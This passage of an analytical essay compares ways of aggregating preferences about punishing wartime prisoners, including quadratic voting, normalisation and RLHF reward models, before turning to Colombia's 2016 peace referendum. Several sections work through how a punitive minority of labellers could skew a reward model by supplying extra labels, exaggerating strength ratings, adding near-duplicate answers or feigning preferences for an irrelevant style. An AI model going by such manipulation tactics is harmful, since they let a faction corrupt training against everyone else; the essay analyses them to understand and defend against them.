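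Under other prices, the number of votes a person buys is not proportional to how much she cares. In *Quadratic Voting*, Lalley and Weyl (2018) consider a price of v raised to the power a for v votes. A person who cares by an amount w then buys votes in proportion to w raised to the power 1/(a − 1). If a is 1.5, someone who cares twice as much buys four times as many votes. If a is 3, she buys only about 41 percent more. As a falls towards 1, the price approaches one credit per vote and the person who cares most buys nearly all the influence, which Lalley and Weyl call a dictatorship of the most intense voter. As a grows without limit, the number of votes each person buys approaches one, as under majority rule. Lalley and Weyl prove that only a quadratic price always picks the side with more at stake.

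Lalley and Weyl assume in their proof that everyone has the same idea of how much a vote matters, and that there are many issues, none very important, so people always have a use for credits they save. They report that the rule holds up fairly well when these conditions fail. In laboratory experiments, people bought votes roughly in proportion to what they had at stake, with some noise.

The assumption that no issue is very important is hard to maintain when the vote decides the fate of prisoners. A prisoner facing decades in a cell has no reason to save credits for a vote on street lighting. He spends all 100 and casts 10 votes, and so does a voter who strongly wants him punished but cares less about the outcome than he does. Because neither can cast more than 10 votes, the tally doesn't reflect how much more the prisoner cares.

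Without a ceiling, quadratic voting has the opposite problem, because it reproduces the utilitarian sum. Suppose the citizens are choosing between punishment and supervision, and they buy votes with money, which they all have plenty of. If punishment wins, each punisher gains k − 1, and the other 80 citizens lose 120 between them. The punishers buy more votes if 20(k − 1) is greater than 120, so k must be more than 7, as before. Quadratic voting gives people a reason to be honest about how strongly they feel, but it also counts an honest desire for prisoners to suffer.

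### The claim to protect minorities

Posner and Weyl present quadratic voting as a cure for the tyranny of the majority. Their main example is Proposition 8, the ballot measure that banned same-sex marriage in California in 2008 with 52 percent of the vote. They suppose that the average same-sex couple would have paid $100,000 for the right to marry and a single gay or lesbian voter $20,000 for the option, a total of $57 billion. To match that, the supporters who made up the margin of victory would have needed to value the ban at $18,750 each, nearly a third of the median household income. Posner and Weyl think $6,000 is more realistic. At that figure, a supporter would have bought three votes and a gay or lesbian opponent ten, and the measure would have failed.

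Posner and Weyl admit that their sums are rough, and they had an interest in the conclusion because they had founded a company to sell quadratic voting. But the example rests on the plausible idea that people usually care more about what affects their own daily lives than the average voter cares about a moral or ideological cause. If that is generally true, counting intensity should help the prisoners, whose own lives are at stake.

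However, averages are a poor guide to a committed minority. Posner and Weyl concede that quadratic voting would not have blocked Proposition 8 if its supporters had felt strongly enough. The punishers, by definition, have unusually strong feelings about others.

The protection also depends on having a vote. Posner and Weyl write that quadratic voting would have been useless against Jim Crow, the racial segregation system in the American South, because Black Southerners could not vote. Prisoners who cannot vote would be in the same position. Without the prisoners' votes, punishment in the example lost by only 200 to 253.

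Posner and Weyl believe that quadratic voting would make voters more willing to let outsiders in. When votes cost money, newcomers have to pay for any influence they use, and if only the existing voters share the proceeds, those voters gain from the newcomers' arrival. This incentive is weak in the post-war scenario because prisoners whose property the government has seized have little to pay with. The proposal also treats the prisoners as a source of revenue without giving them a share. If the government uses credits instead of money and cancels them once spent, the citizens get nothing for admitting the prisoners.

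### Objections to buying influence

When votes cost money, wealth buys political influence. A rich person and a poor person may care equally about the prisoners, but the rich one will pay more because she can spare the money more easily. Posner and Weyl reply that making the price the square of the number of votes limits this advantage. To match a thousand poor people who each buy one vote for a dollar, a rich person would have to spend $1 million, and the poor would share in the proceeds. They add that wealth already buys influence through lobbying and campaign donations.

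These replies are reasonable but incomplete. A formal rule that sells extra votes makes it explicit that poorer citizens have less say, which lobbying does not. Giving everyone an equal budget of credits removes this problem, because everyone then has the same opportunity to influence the result, even if people use it differently. Posner and Weyl offer this version for anyone unconvinced by their defence of using money, and Lalley and Weyl build their model on it.

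Credits do not resolve the economist Tyler Cowen's objection. In *My thoughts on quadratic voting and politics as education* (Marginal Revolution, 2015), he says he would gladly see same-sex marriage legal across the United States, but that on the whole he fears the intense preferences of minorities and does not want to encourage them. He argues that a voting rule should help people form better preferences as well as turn existing ones into outcomes. If intense groups know they can buy a result, they will find it easier to recruit members and raise funds, and they will have less need to persuade anyone.

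In *Tyler Cowen on quadratic voting*, Posner replies that minorities who can never win votes turn to strikes, boycotts and disruption. Quadratic voting would let them act on their feelings within the system while partly compensating everyone else. He doubts that losing repeatedly persuades people they were wrong, and says there are no good theories of how preferences change.

Posner's answer works better for a group that wants to marry or keep its land than for one that wants others to suffer. The compensation goes to voters in equal shares, and no share of the punishers' money would make up for ten years in prison. Cowen's worry fits the example closely, because a punitive movement under a budget system gains most by recruiting people who will put this one cause above everything else, including schools and taxes. Five more such recruits would have turned the movement's defeat in the example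 into a victory. Neither Cowen nor Posner cites evidence on whether a voting rule makes people more extreme, so that question remains open.

Lalley and Weyl themselves advise against high-stakes political uses until people have tried the method on a smaller scale. They are more confident about surveys, where early studies suggest that it reveals preferences better than existing methods do. The wartime polls on Japan did not show which of the people who wanted severity would have given up influence over something else to get it, but a budget survey could have.

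### Putting everyone on the same scale

Instead of running a vote, an AI might be able to infer each person's utilities for every option from what they say and do. It could then put everyone's utilities on a common scale before adding them up, so that nobody dominates merely by having large numbers. This rescaling is called normalisation.

The most familiar method sets each person's worst option at 0 and best at 1. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, the philosophers Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord prefer to equalise the variance, which is the average squared distance of a person's utilities from their mean. This is meant to give each person or theory an "equal say". The paper is mainly about how to weigh rival moral theories, but it also presents the method as a candidate for comparing people.

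They explain the idea with a budget. Everyone starts out indifferent between all the options and has the same credit to spend on moving away from indifference. If distance is measured as in ordinary geometry, equal credit gives everyone the same variance.

Variance normalisation scales everyone's utilities to a variance of 1. With only three options, punishment then loses whatever k is. The gap between a punisher's best and worst options is about 2.45 when k is 2, and it shrinks towards 2.12 as k grows. If the electorate includes the former enemies, stronger feeling can even give the punishers a worse result. Supervision wins when k is 6 and leniency wins when k is 7, because the more of her scale a punisher uses for punishment, the less she has left for her preference for supervision over leniency.

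### A person who accepts only one outcome

Cederborg considers an AI that uses this method to choose among all its possible actions. He imagines a man named Bob who gives one outcome the highest utility and every other outcome the lowest. Cederborg concludes that Bob would outvote billions of ordinary people, even if they considered his outcome the worst possible.

He does not spell out the arithmetic, which is as follows. Suppose there are n options, and Bob gives 1 to his favourite and 0 to the rest. His mean utility is 1/n and his variance is (1/n)(1 − 1/n), so his standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is close to 1/√n when n is large. To bring the variance to 1, the AI divides Bob's utilities by that standard deviation, which widens the gap between his favourite and everything else from 1 to about √n.

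A woman who gives 1 to half of the options and 0 to the other half has a variance of 1/4 and a standard deviation of 1/2, so her gap becomes 2. With 10,000 options, Bob's gap is about 100, so it takes more than 50 people like her to outweigh him.

Bob would need about 2.6 × 10²⁰ options to outweigh eight billion people. A powerful AI could have that many, since it could choose between an enormous number of slightly different worlds. It could also hand control to a successor, and Cederborg argues that the choice of successor is the only one Bob would care about. In one family of possible successors, every person has a delegate with anywhere from 0 to 10²⁰ votes, so the vote counts of just two delegates allow 10⁴⁰ combinations.

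Bob's advantage has the same source as the punisher's under quadratic voting. Each has a fixed budget, and putting weight w on an option uses w² of it. Someone who puts everything on one of ten issues therefore casts √10 times as many votes on it as someone who spreads her credits evenly. With 10,000 options, the advantage is a factor of √10,000, or 100. A rule that barely keeps punishers from controlling the outcome on a short ballot can let them control it when the list of options is very long.

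Hardly anyone is as single-minded as Bob, but people don't have to be, because the result depends on the share of the options a person would accept.

| Share of options a person accepts | Gap between accepted and rejected options after scaling |
|---|---|
| Half | 2 |
| One in ten | 3.3 |
| One in a hundred | 10 |
| One in ten thousand | 100 |

Suppose an AI compares thousands of detailed policies for the prisoners. The 20 punishers all accept the same 1% of them, which are extremely harsh, and the 80 other citizens all accept the same 50%, which are fairly mild. The punishers' combined weight is 201 and the others' is 160, so the AI picks a harsh policy. The punishers outweigh the others because they accept so few policies, and none of them needs to exaggerate or have an unusually large k.

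### Whether dread gains the same advantage

A method that favours people who want only one thing should also favour people who fear only one thing. A prisoner who gives 0 to one of the 10,000 options and 1 to all the others has the same variance as Bob, so his gap is also about 100. If he fears the outcome Bob wants, the two cancel out and everyone else decides.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues regard it as a strength that their method treats a few very good outcomes the same way as a few very bad ones, and they reject two rival methods that lack this symmetry. Their method therefore does not give a strong wish for cruelty more weight than a strong fear.

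The prisoner is still at a disadvantage in practice, because real fears are seldom so narrow. A prisoner dreads most forms of suffering, whereas a punisher can want one in particular. Cederborg observes that an ordinary person has a great many options that are close to the worst possible, since small changes to a terrible outcome usually leave it terrible. A prisoner who dreads one policy in ten has a gap of 3.3. Thirty such prisoners have a combined gap of 100, about the same as Bob's alone. Prisoners whom the AI leaves out of the electorate have no weight, however strongly they feel.

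Cederborg finds a related flaw in a proposal to have representatives of everyone bargain over what an AI should do. If they fail to agree, one randomly chosen person decides, so those who would do the most harm if chosen can demand the largest concessions.

### Other scales and their costs

Scoring everyone's worst option 0 and best option 1 would remove Bob's advantage, because the gap between his best and worst options would be 1, like everyone else's, no matter how many options there were. In the example electorate, punishment would get 20 points from the citizens, against 60 for leniency and slightly more for supervision, and could not win at any value of k.

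But this method also discards most of what the prisoners have at stake, because their dread of punishment would count for no more than the distaste of a citizen who faces none. The method protects the prisoners only because most of the citizens oppose punishment, and it would do little for them if most wanted it. In that respect it is closer to majority rule than to the utilitarian sum.

Scaling from 0 to 1 also has a subtler bias, toward theories that sort all actions into just two categories. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe a woman who is almost certain that she should do the most good, where outcomes range from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy ones. She gives a 1 percent chance to a theory on which every action is either permitted or forbidden, and lying is forbidden. After scaling, a lie scores 0 on the strict theory, the same as ten billion lives of agony on the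 other. She must therefore tell the truth to a murderer at her door, even if her family dies.

People can differ in how much of their preference scale an issue takes up. A punisher who judges every policy only by whether the prisoners suffer or get away with it uses her whole scale on them. A citizen whose scale runs from human extinction to a world without disease has almost none of it left for the prisoners. If the AI fits everyone's preferences to the same range across everything it might ever do, the citizen will have little influence on how the prisoners are treated, though she may care about it at least as much as the punisher does.

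Variance normalisation also depends on how someone lists the options. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, Stuart Armstrong shows that adding an exact copy of an option can change everyone's weight. He worries about options that differ only in ways nobody cares about, such as the colour of the ink in a proposal. Scaling from 0 to 1 does not have this defect.

In the example electorate, leniency wins when the former enemies are included and k is 7. If leniency is listed as 98 separate options that differ only in ink colour, supervision wins instead, even though nobody's preferences have changed. Supervision is now one of a hundred options, and the scaling gives more weight to the citizens who favour it because what they want is rare. Armstrong also notes that none of these methods is immune to lying, so exaggeration can still work.

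### Whether intensities can be compared at all

All these sums rest on the assumption that one person's unit of utility equals another's, which economists have long doubted. A person's choices between gambles can show that she prefers coffee to tea twice as much as she prefers tea to water, but not whether she prefers coffee to tea more than her neighbour prefers beer to vodka. This is because each person's unit of utility is arbitrary, and multiplying all her utilities by a thousand would not change her choices.

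This affects the meaning of k. The gamble that defines k compares a punisher's wish for punishment with her own preference for supervision over leniency, which the example sets at 1 point. A punisher may have a large k because she longs for punishment, or because she wants it only moderately but sees almost no difference between supervision and leniency. Two punishers with the same k would accept the same gambles, and the utilitarian sum would treat them alike, even if their reasons differed in this way.

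Someone therefore has to choose an exchange rate between a punisher's points and everyone else's. If each of her points is worth one of theirs, punishment wins among the citizens when k exceeds 7. If each is worth two, the threshold falls to 4, and if each is worth half, it rises to 13. The prisoners' points need a rate as well. If they counted for half, including them would no longer make leniency win, and supervision would lead by 275 to 270. No gamble or poll can settle these rates, and in the post-war scenario the winning side would choose them.

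Philosophers disagree about how hard it is to compare the strength of different people's preferences. Coakley (2015), in *Interpersonal comparisons of the good*, considers the difficulty a limit on what we can know, not a proof that comparison is impossible. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave the matter open. They say normalisation might reveal how people's preferences really compare. It might also be a fair way to treat people whose preferences differ in strength, because it stops a utility monster from dominating the result. Or it might be a practical way to reach a decision when there is no fact about whose preference is stronger.

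If scaling people equally shows how strongly they actually feel, then a prisoner's dread of ten years in harsh conditions is no stronger than a citizen's distaste for the policy, which is hard to believe. If it is only a fair way to share out influence, the prisoner can reply that an equal say is not obviously fair when he has so much more to lose. A punisher who claims to feel more than anyone else can make the same reply.

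People often compare how strongly they and others feel, as when they give up a seat to someone in pain. Few would doubt that ten years in a harsh prison matter more to the prisoner than to a stranger who likes to think of him there. Such rough judgements are a good reason to count the prisoners and give their suffering great weight. But they are not precise enough to tell a k of 20 from a k of 22, and under the utilitarian sum that difference decides whether all thirty prisoners go free or go to prison.

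## What happens when an AI is trained on human comparisons

RLHF relies on people's choices between pairs of answers. Developers of language models seldom ask anyone for utilities. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes RLHF as one part of the training that follows a model's initial learning from text. Developers also train models on example answers and on problems whose solutions a program can check. No program can check whether a prisoner deserves leniency, so human comparisons probably matter more for that question than for arithmetic.

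Suppose the winning government commissions a model to recommend how to treat former enemies. The developers take a language model that already follows instructions and have it write two recommendations about the same prisoner, one for supervision and one for punishment. A labeller, someone hired to compare answers, picks the one they think is better. The developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which scores answers.

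Training relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of someone picking answer A over answer B depends only on the gap between their scores. The chance is 1/(1 + e^(−gap)), so a gap of 0 gives 50 percent and a gap of 2 gives about 88 percent. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the loss, which for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the chance that the reward model gave to the labeller's choice. The loss is 0.13 if the chosen answer was 2 points ahead and 2.13 if it was 2 points behind.

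The developers then train the language model, which researchers now call the policy, to write answers with high scores. A penalty keeps the model from changing too much. In the ideal case that Halpern and colleagues describe, each answer's new probability is its old one multiplied by e^(β × score), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. β is larger when the developers push harder for high scores.

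### The voting rule inside the reward model

A reward model gives one score to each answer even when labellers disagree, so training works as a voting rule. An and Du identify this rule as the Borda count, in which each voter gives an option one point for every option ranked below it. Halpern and colleagues state the theorem that a reward model ranks answers by their Borda scores if it is free to give every answer any score and has enough comparisons to reveal what share of people prefer each answer to each of the others.

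The proof uses win rates, because an answer's Borda score amounts to how often people prefer it to another answer drawn at random. If the reward model predicts too low or too high an average win rate for an answer, raising or lowering the reward it assigns that answer reduces the loss. At the best fit, every answer's predicted average win rate therefore equals its actual one. Answers with higher rewards always have higher predicted averages, so the answers with the highest actual win rates must have the highest rewards.

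The table below gives the results for the 100 citizens of the example electorate. The last two rows assume that the policy starts out equally likely to recommend each treatment.

| | Leniency | Supervision | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda count | 120 | 140 | 40 |
| Average win rate | 60% | 70% | 20% |
| Score, with punishment set at 0 | 1.24 | 1.55 | 0 |
| Share of recommendations when β = 1 | 38% | 51% | 11% |
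| Share of recommendations when β = 5 | 18% | 82% | under 0.1% |

If the 30 former enemies also compare answers, leniency wins with 180 points, against 170 for supervision and 40 for punishment.

Many developers have several people label each pair, keep the majority's choice and discard the rest as noise. Halpern and colleagues point out that doing this before training produces Copeland's rule instead of Borda's. Copeland's rule ranks options by how many pairwise majority contests they win. Among the citizens, supervision wins two contests, leniency one and punishment none, the same order as under Borda. The two rules disagree once some people supply more labels than others.

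Real reward models cannot score each answer independently, because they use one set of parameters to score all answers to all prompts. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that such a model can rank one answer below another even when every labeller preferred the first. So although the Borda count is a good guide to what RLHF tends to do, it does not guarantee the result for a particular prisoner.

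### What a comparison records

The punishers' k doesn't appear in the table because a punisher who slightly prefers punishment picks the same answer as one who strongly prefers it, and each pick counts once. Under the utilitarian sum, punishment won among the citizens once k passed 7. Under RLHF, punishment stays at 40 points for any k, provided that everyone always picks the answer they prefer.

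People don't always pick the option they prefer, and the Bradley–Terry model assumes that they waver when they care little. Suppose the citizens choose with the probabilities the model predicts from their utilities, and the punishers have a k so large that they never waver about punishment. Some of the other 80 will occasionally pick punishment by mistake or on a whim. Punishment rises from 40 points to 71, while supervision falls to 119 and leniency to 110. Raising k further wouldn't give punishment more points, because the punishers already pick it every time.

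The punishers would gain far more if the other 80 stopped paying attention and chose at random. Punishment would then win with 120 points, against 100 for supervision and 80 for leniency. RLHF's protection against an intense minority thus depends on everyone else caring enough to read both answers.

Halpern and colleagues show that ordinary comparisons cannot, in general, reveal which answer has the highest total utility, because populations with very different intensities of preference can produce the same win rates. They also report that asking each person for two comparisons instead of one can, under some assumptions, reveal how preferences vary across the population. A developer could then maximise whatever total she chose, which would let her take account of how much the prisoners dread punishment, but also of how much the punishers want it.

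### How extra labels restore the bonus

RLHF counts labels, and some people may supply more of them than others. Suppose each punisher supplies m times as many comparisons as each non-punisher, spread evenly over the three pairs. Leniency still has 120 points, supervision has 120 + 20m, and punishment has 40m. Punishment overtakes leniency when m exceeds 3 and overtakes supervision when m exceeds 6.

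At m = 6 the punishers supply 60 percent of the labels, so they can supply more than half and still lose. Their labels also help supervision, which they prefer to leniency. Supervision is nobody's last choice, and Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broadly acceptable answers over those with narrower support.

Taking the majority label for each pair removes this protection. Punishment then wins both its comparisons once the punishers supply more than half of the labels, which happens when m exceeds 4. At m = 5, a reward model trained on all the labels would favour supervision by 220 points to 200, while one trained on majority labels would favour punishment. A developer who discards minority labels as noise therefore makes it easier for a punitive group that labels more than its share to determine the result.

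If the former enemies also label, m must exceed 7.5 under Borda and 5.5 under majority labels. They probably would not be labellers, though. Bachmann and colleagues observe that labellers are often crowdworkers, and that people with a stake in a system are typically not among them. Lambert adds that many developers now use a language model to make the comparisons, in which case the labels reflect that model's judgement and the public may have no say.

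An unrepresentative pool has the same effect as a large m. The punishers could supply 60 percent of the labels if they were a fifth of the labellers and each supplied six times as many labels as anyone else, or if they were 60 percent of the labellers and everyone supplied the same number. If a developer had recruited only from the American infantrymen surveyed in Europe in 1944, most of whom wanted to wipe out the Japanese nation, the punishers would have passed the threshold for majority labels, and perhaps the one for Borda too.

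Limiting how many comparisons each person may supply, or giving each person's comparisons the same total weight, removes the extra influence people would gain by supplying more. Neither method corrects for a skewed pool of participants or for one person who signs up under several names.

The choice of answers to compare also affects the result. Language models produce many versions of the same answer, and Halpern and colleagues explain that adding near-duplicates can change the scores. When everyone supplies the same number of labels, near-duplicates cannot make punishment win in the example, because supervision does at least as well as every other answer, whichever answer they are compared with. But suppose m is 5 and the labellers see four wordings of the recommendation to punish instead of one, with no consistent preference among the wordings. Each wording now scores 470, ahead of supervision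 at 460. Supervision had been ahead because of its large margin over leniency, and that comparison is now a smaller part of its average.

Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers that closely resemble many others. Someone still has to decide which answers count as close. A computer program may treat ten years in prison and twelve years as near-duplicates, even though the two extra years would matter to a prisoner.

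### Labels for how much better an answer is

Some developers explicitly reintroduce intensity by asking labellers how strongly they prefer an answer. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had people mark one answer as slightly better, better or much better than the other, then multiplied the loss for each comparison by 1, 2 or 3 respectively. They note that this can be seen as sampling the stronger comparisons repeatedly, so one "much better" label counts as much as three "slightly better" labels. The method scored 92.7 percent on a standard test of reward models, compared with 91.5 percent when they ignored strength.

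In the example, a punisher who always marks "much better" while everyone else marks "slightly better" has an m of 3. Supervision still wins, by 180 points to 120, because the scale caps her m at 3. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes weights of 10, 3 and 1, taken from an earlier project in which an AI model judged the strength of each preference. If labellers could assign those weights themselves, the punishers could reach an m of 10, and punishment would win by 400 to 320. They would lose this advantage if the other 80 citizens, through strong feeling or exaggeration, also marked punishment as much worse than the alternatives.

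Wang and colleagues also filtered their labels in a way that happens to weaken a punitive minority. Three to five people labelled most pairs, and the researchers averaged the three labels closest to one another. If one punisher disagrees with four others, the average excludes her label. If a fifth of labellers are punishers and the developers draw five at random for each pair, punishers will be the majority for only about 6 percent of pairs.

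The researchers also dropped pairs on which people disagreed too much. They removed 10 percent because even the three closest labels were far apart, and 22 percent because the labels averaged about zero. If the public is divided over prisoners, many comparisons about them would be dropped, and the reward model would have to score answers about prisoners by generalising from other subjects.

It is unclear how much strength labels help. *ResponseRank* (2025) tested them on a dataset from 227 crowdworkers, who had marked each preference as clear or slight. Using the labels improved accuracy by 0.6 percentage points, which could easily have been due to chance. The time people took to answer was not a useful sign of strength either, possibly because they were also answering other questions.

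Lambert reports that developers usually reduce strength labels to a plain choice, and that Meta used the strength labels to train Llama 2 but dropped them for Llama 3. Other researchers still use them. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reuses the multiplied loss, and *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) also trains on both the direction and the strength of each preference. So whether a group with intense preferences gets extra weight may depend on a technical choice a developer made to raise a test score by a point.

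### Labellers who misreport

People can also lie about which answer they prefer, but the punishers in the example would gain nothing by doing so. If they claimed to like supervision least, leniency would win by 140 to 120.

The citizens who favour leniency have more to gain from misreporting their preferences. If 21 of those 40 falsely claim to prefer punishment to supervision, supervision drops to 119 points and leniency wins with 120. If all 40 do it, and the 40 who favour supervision respond by falsely claiming to prefer punishment to leniency, leniency gets 80 points, supervision 100 and punishment 120. Punishment then wins although 80 of the 100 citizens like it least and the punishers have told the truth. Majority labels would not prevent this, because punishment would also beat each alternative by 60 to 40.

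*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) examines methods that estimate a separate reward function for each labeller and then combine them. It proves that when one such method adds up the estimates, a single dishonest labeller can make the result almost as bad as possible for everyone else. The proof uses a feature of the answers that nobody cares about. Suppose all the harsh recommendations, and only those, are written in an old-fashioned legal style. A labeller who wants punishment but is outweighed by the others can pretend to strongly prefer that style. Nobody else has a preference about style, so nothing offsets hers, and the AI recommends punishment.

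The example in the proof also requires the other labellers to have mild preferences that, combined, are about as strong as the strongest preference one labeller can express. This resembles an intense minority facing a lukewarm majority. These methods infer intensity from consistency, because under the Bradley–Terry model a person who always makes the same choice seems to care more. A labeller can therefore exaggerate a preference by choosing the same way every time.

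A method is strategyproof if nobody gains by misreporting their preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with N labellers, any strategyproof method can achieve only 1/N of the total welfare of the best possible policy, or one percent with 100 labellers. This follows from an old result about voting, which shows that when there are at least three options, a strategyproof rule must always follow one particular voter, choose between two fixed options, or pick among such rules by lottery.

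In the scenario, drawing one citizen at random and doing what she wants would be strategyproof, but punishment would have a one-in-five chance of being chosen. A majority vote between leniency and supervision would also be strategyproof, and supervision would win 60 to 40. Punishment could not win that vote, but only because somebody had removed it from the options beforehand.

### The median remedy and what it costs

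Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method that is approximately strategyproof. It estimates how much weight each labeller puts on each feature of an answer, such as its harshness, and takes the median for each feature instead of the sum. Because the estimates are uncertain, it picks the policy that does best under the least favourable medians consistent with the data.

Suppose 80 labellers give harshness a weight of −1 and 20 punitive labellers give it +10. The average is +1.2, so a method that adds up the weights would favour harshness. The median is −1, and it would stay there even if the punitive labellers claimed a weight of 1,000. Using the median also counts each person once, however many comparisons they supply. Of the methods considered here, it does the most to remove the extra influence of intense preferences, real or pretended.

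It requires that the AI can adjust every feature independently, which is doubtful for the treatment of prisoners, since no policy can combine full rights with a ban from public office. It also needs a lot of data. The guaranteed limit on what a liar can gain shrinks only with the square root of the number of comparisons per labeller, so halving the limit takes four times as many comparisons. These have to cover every kind of policy the AI might adopt, including terrible ones, because a lie could push the AI towards any of them.

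The number of comparisons needed from each person also rises with the number of labellers. One part of the guaranteed limit on error grows in proportion to the number of labellers, so a pool ten times as large needs a hundred times as many comparisons from each person to keep that part constant. This would be very expensive for developers who want a large and representative pool.

Kleine Buening and colleagues' claim that the method approaches the best total welfare also relies on the median being close to the average when there are many labellers. That is reasonable if opinions are spread evenly around the middle, but it fails in the example above, where the median and the average have opposite signs. This failure limits the influence of punitive minorities, but it can also hurt the prisoners. If 30 of 130 labellers dread punishment and everyone else mildly favours it, the median favours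 punishment however strong the dread is.

### The complaint that minorities count too little

Much of the research on RLHF addresses the opposite concern, that minorities have too little influence. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) argues that a single reward model neglects minorities, and proves that the harm to a group grows as its preferences become more distinctive and its share of the data shrinks. In one experiment, 80 percent of the comparisons favoured film reviews with a positive tone and 20 percent favoured short ones. The trained model's reviews were positive but did not reflect the preference for short ones.

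In another experiment, GPT-4 simulated two groups of labellers with different tastes. When the groups were equal in size, the reward model correctly predicted one group's choices 67 percent of the time and the other's 70 percent. When the first group was ten times as large, the model correctly predicted that group's choices 72 percent of the time and the smaller group's only 42 percent, which is worse than chance.

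The proposed remedy has two stages. First, an algorithm sorts labellers into groups by assigning each person to the reward model that best predicts her choices, retraining each model on the choices of the people assigned to it, and repeating. The developers then train the policy to raise the score of whichever group is worst off. In a test against the untrained model, answers from this method won 57.5 percent of the time by one group's standards and 60 percent by the other's. With a single reward model trained on data in which one group outnumbered the other ten to one, the win rates were 55 and 45 percent, respectively.

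This helps people who want shorter reviews, and nobody else suffers much. When the minority wants to punish, the outcome depends on how the groups' scores compare. With the utilities in the example electorate, the worst-off group gets 0 under leniency, 1 under supervision and 0 under punishment. Supervision wins for any value of k, even if the former enemies form a group of their own. The result depends only on the worst-off group's utility, so a punisher's delight at the thought of punishment has no effect.

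The outcome does depend on how miserable the punishers seem under the alternatives, which comparisons do not reveal. The Bradley–Terry loss uses only the gaps between scores, so subtracting 2 from all of the punishers' scores would fit their choices exactly as well. The punishers would then have −2 under leniency and −1 under supervision. If k is at least 2, the worst-off group under punishment still has 0, so punishment wins, even though the punishers' preferences are the same and only the arbitrary starting point of their scores has moved.

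Group size makes no difference to the rule, so two punishers could get the outcome they want as easily as twenty. Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that labellers can manipulate it. In their example, a labeller gets a better result by pretending to dislike the fair compromise, which makes her seem the one who would be worst off. A punisher could do the same by claiming that she finds supervision as unbearable as letting the prisoners go.

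In practice, a very small group may gain less than this suggests. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) found that the method serves a minority less well as the minority's share of the data falls, and proposed a way for groups to share what their reward models learn. Such an improvement would help a punitive minority as much as any other.

Halpern and colleagues describe several other ways to preserve disagreement. One is to push the policy less hard towards high scores. In the example, a β of 1 instead of 5 would raise the share of recommendations for punishment from almost nothing to 11 percent, or about three of the 30 prisoners. Another is to train several reward models that together reflect the population and draw one at random each time. If a fifth of the draws selected a model that reflected the punishers' views, about six prisoners would go to prison in harsh conditions. Such variety is useful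 for poems or recipes, but here it would make a prisoner's fate depend on luck.

Personalisation, which gives each user answers suited to her preferences, avoids the problem only when those answers affect nobody else. An AI can tell a punisher what she wants to hear about the prisoners, but all citizens must share one policy for how each prisoner is treated.

The prisoners are also a minority, and they seem to have a better claim to these protections than the punishers because they have more at stake. But the MaxMin-RLHF algorithm groups people by the answers they choose. The prisoners rank the three treatments exactly as the 40 citizens who favour leniency do, so the algorithm would probably put all 70 in one group with one reward model. The punishers choose differently from everyone else, so they would get their own reward model.

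## Colombia's peace vote and the case for deferring to victims

People harmed by the losing side are another minority with much at stake, and those who would refuse to give extra influence to people who want harsh punishment might willingly give it to victims. Whether this would help the punitive minority depends on what victims want and who speaks for them. Colombia is a good place to look for evidence on both because its voters rejected a peace agreement that its leaders had negotiated, and researchers studied the views of the people closest to the war.

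### Why victims might deserve more weight

The case for giving victims' preferences extra weight starts with what victims stand to gain or lose. A settlement can decide whether the man who kidnapped a woman's brother moves back to her town, and whether he has to tell her where the body is. If the settlement collapses, the fighting will probably return to her town long before it reaches the capital, and most other citizens will only read about it.

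Victims also know things that other voters don't. The Americans who in 1944 badly underestimated how many people had died in the German camps could have learned a great deal from a survivor. Yet others have often ignored victims. The relatives of murdered South African activists could not hold up the deal that took away their chance to take the killers to court. A majority vote may give victims little more power, because they are usually outnumbered, and in many wars they are also poor and live far from the capital.

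In *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), the philosopher Harry Brighouse and the economist Marc Fleurbaey argue that people's power over a decision should be proportional to their stakes in it, a principle that would support giving victims extra weight. A woman with five times as much to gain or lose as her neighbour would have five times the say, and equal votes would be right only where stakes are equal.

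The same principle gives weight to the prisoners. In the example electorate, a former enemy's best and worst options are 10 points apart, compared with 2 points for a citizen who favours leniency or supervision. If that gap measures a person's stake, each former enemy should have five times as much power as such a citizen. A government that uses the principle to give victims five votes each cannot consistently deny prisoners a vote.

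If a strong wish counts as a stake, a punisher's stake is k, and the principle has the same weakness as the utilitarian sum. If only effects on a person's own life count, a punisher who lost nobody has hardly any stake. A victim has a real one, though it may be smaller than her past suffering suggests, because the principle counts only what the decision can still change for her.

The argument that victims have earned a say through their suffering, whatever the decision now does for them, is about what the country owes them. It would justify giving extra votes to victims and not to prisoners, but it doesn't establish how many extra votes someone should get for having been kidnapped. A country can also meet that obligation in other ways, such as giving victims money or telling them the truth about what happened to the dead.

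### A peace accord that the voters rejected

The Revolutionary Armed Forces of Colombia (FARC), a Marxist guerrilla group, fought the Colombian state for half a century. Landowners, drug traffickers and others set up right-wing paramilitary armies to fight the guerrillas. *Who Shot the Bullets?* (Kreiman and Masullo, 2020) cites an estimate that the war killed about 200,000 people between 1958 and 2012, more than 80 percent of them civilians.

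President Juan Manuel Santos's government opened formal talks with the FARC in October 2012. In 2014 the negotiators brought five delegations of twelve victims each to Havana, where the talks took place, to tell both sides what had happened to them. The United Nations, Colombia's National University and the Catholic bishops' conference chose the sixty delegates, who included people harmed by the guerrillas, the paramilitaries and the army. The delegates could testify and make proposals but had no vote on the text of the agreement.

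The accord that the two sides signed in September 2016 let FARC leaders avoid prison if they confessed and made amends to their victims, and it let the FARC take part in elections. The law did not require a popular vote, but Santos called one to give the accord more legitimacy. On 2 October, 50.22 percent voted No (Arjona, *War Dynamics and the "NO" Vote in the Colombian Referendum*), a margin of about 53,000 votes (Álvarez-Vanegas, Garzón-Vergara and Bernal 2016, *Voting for Peace*). The polls had all predicted a clear Yes.

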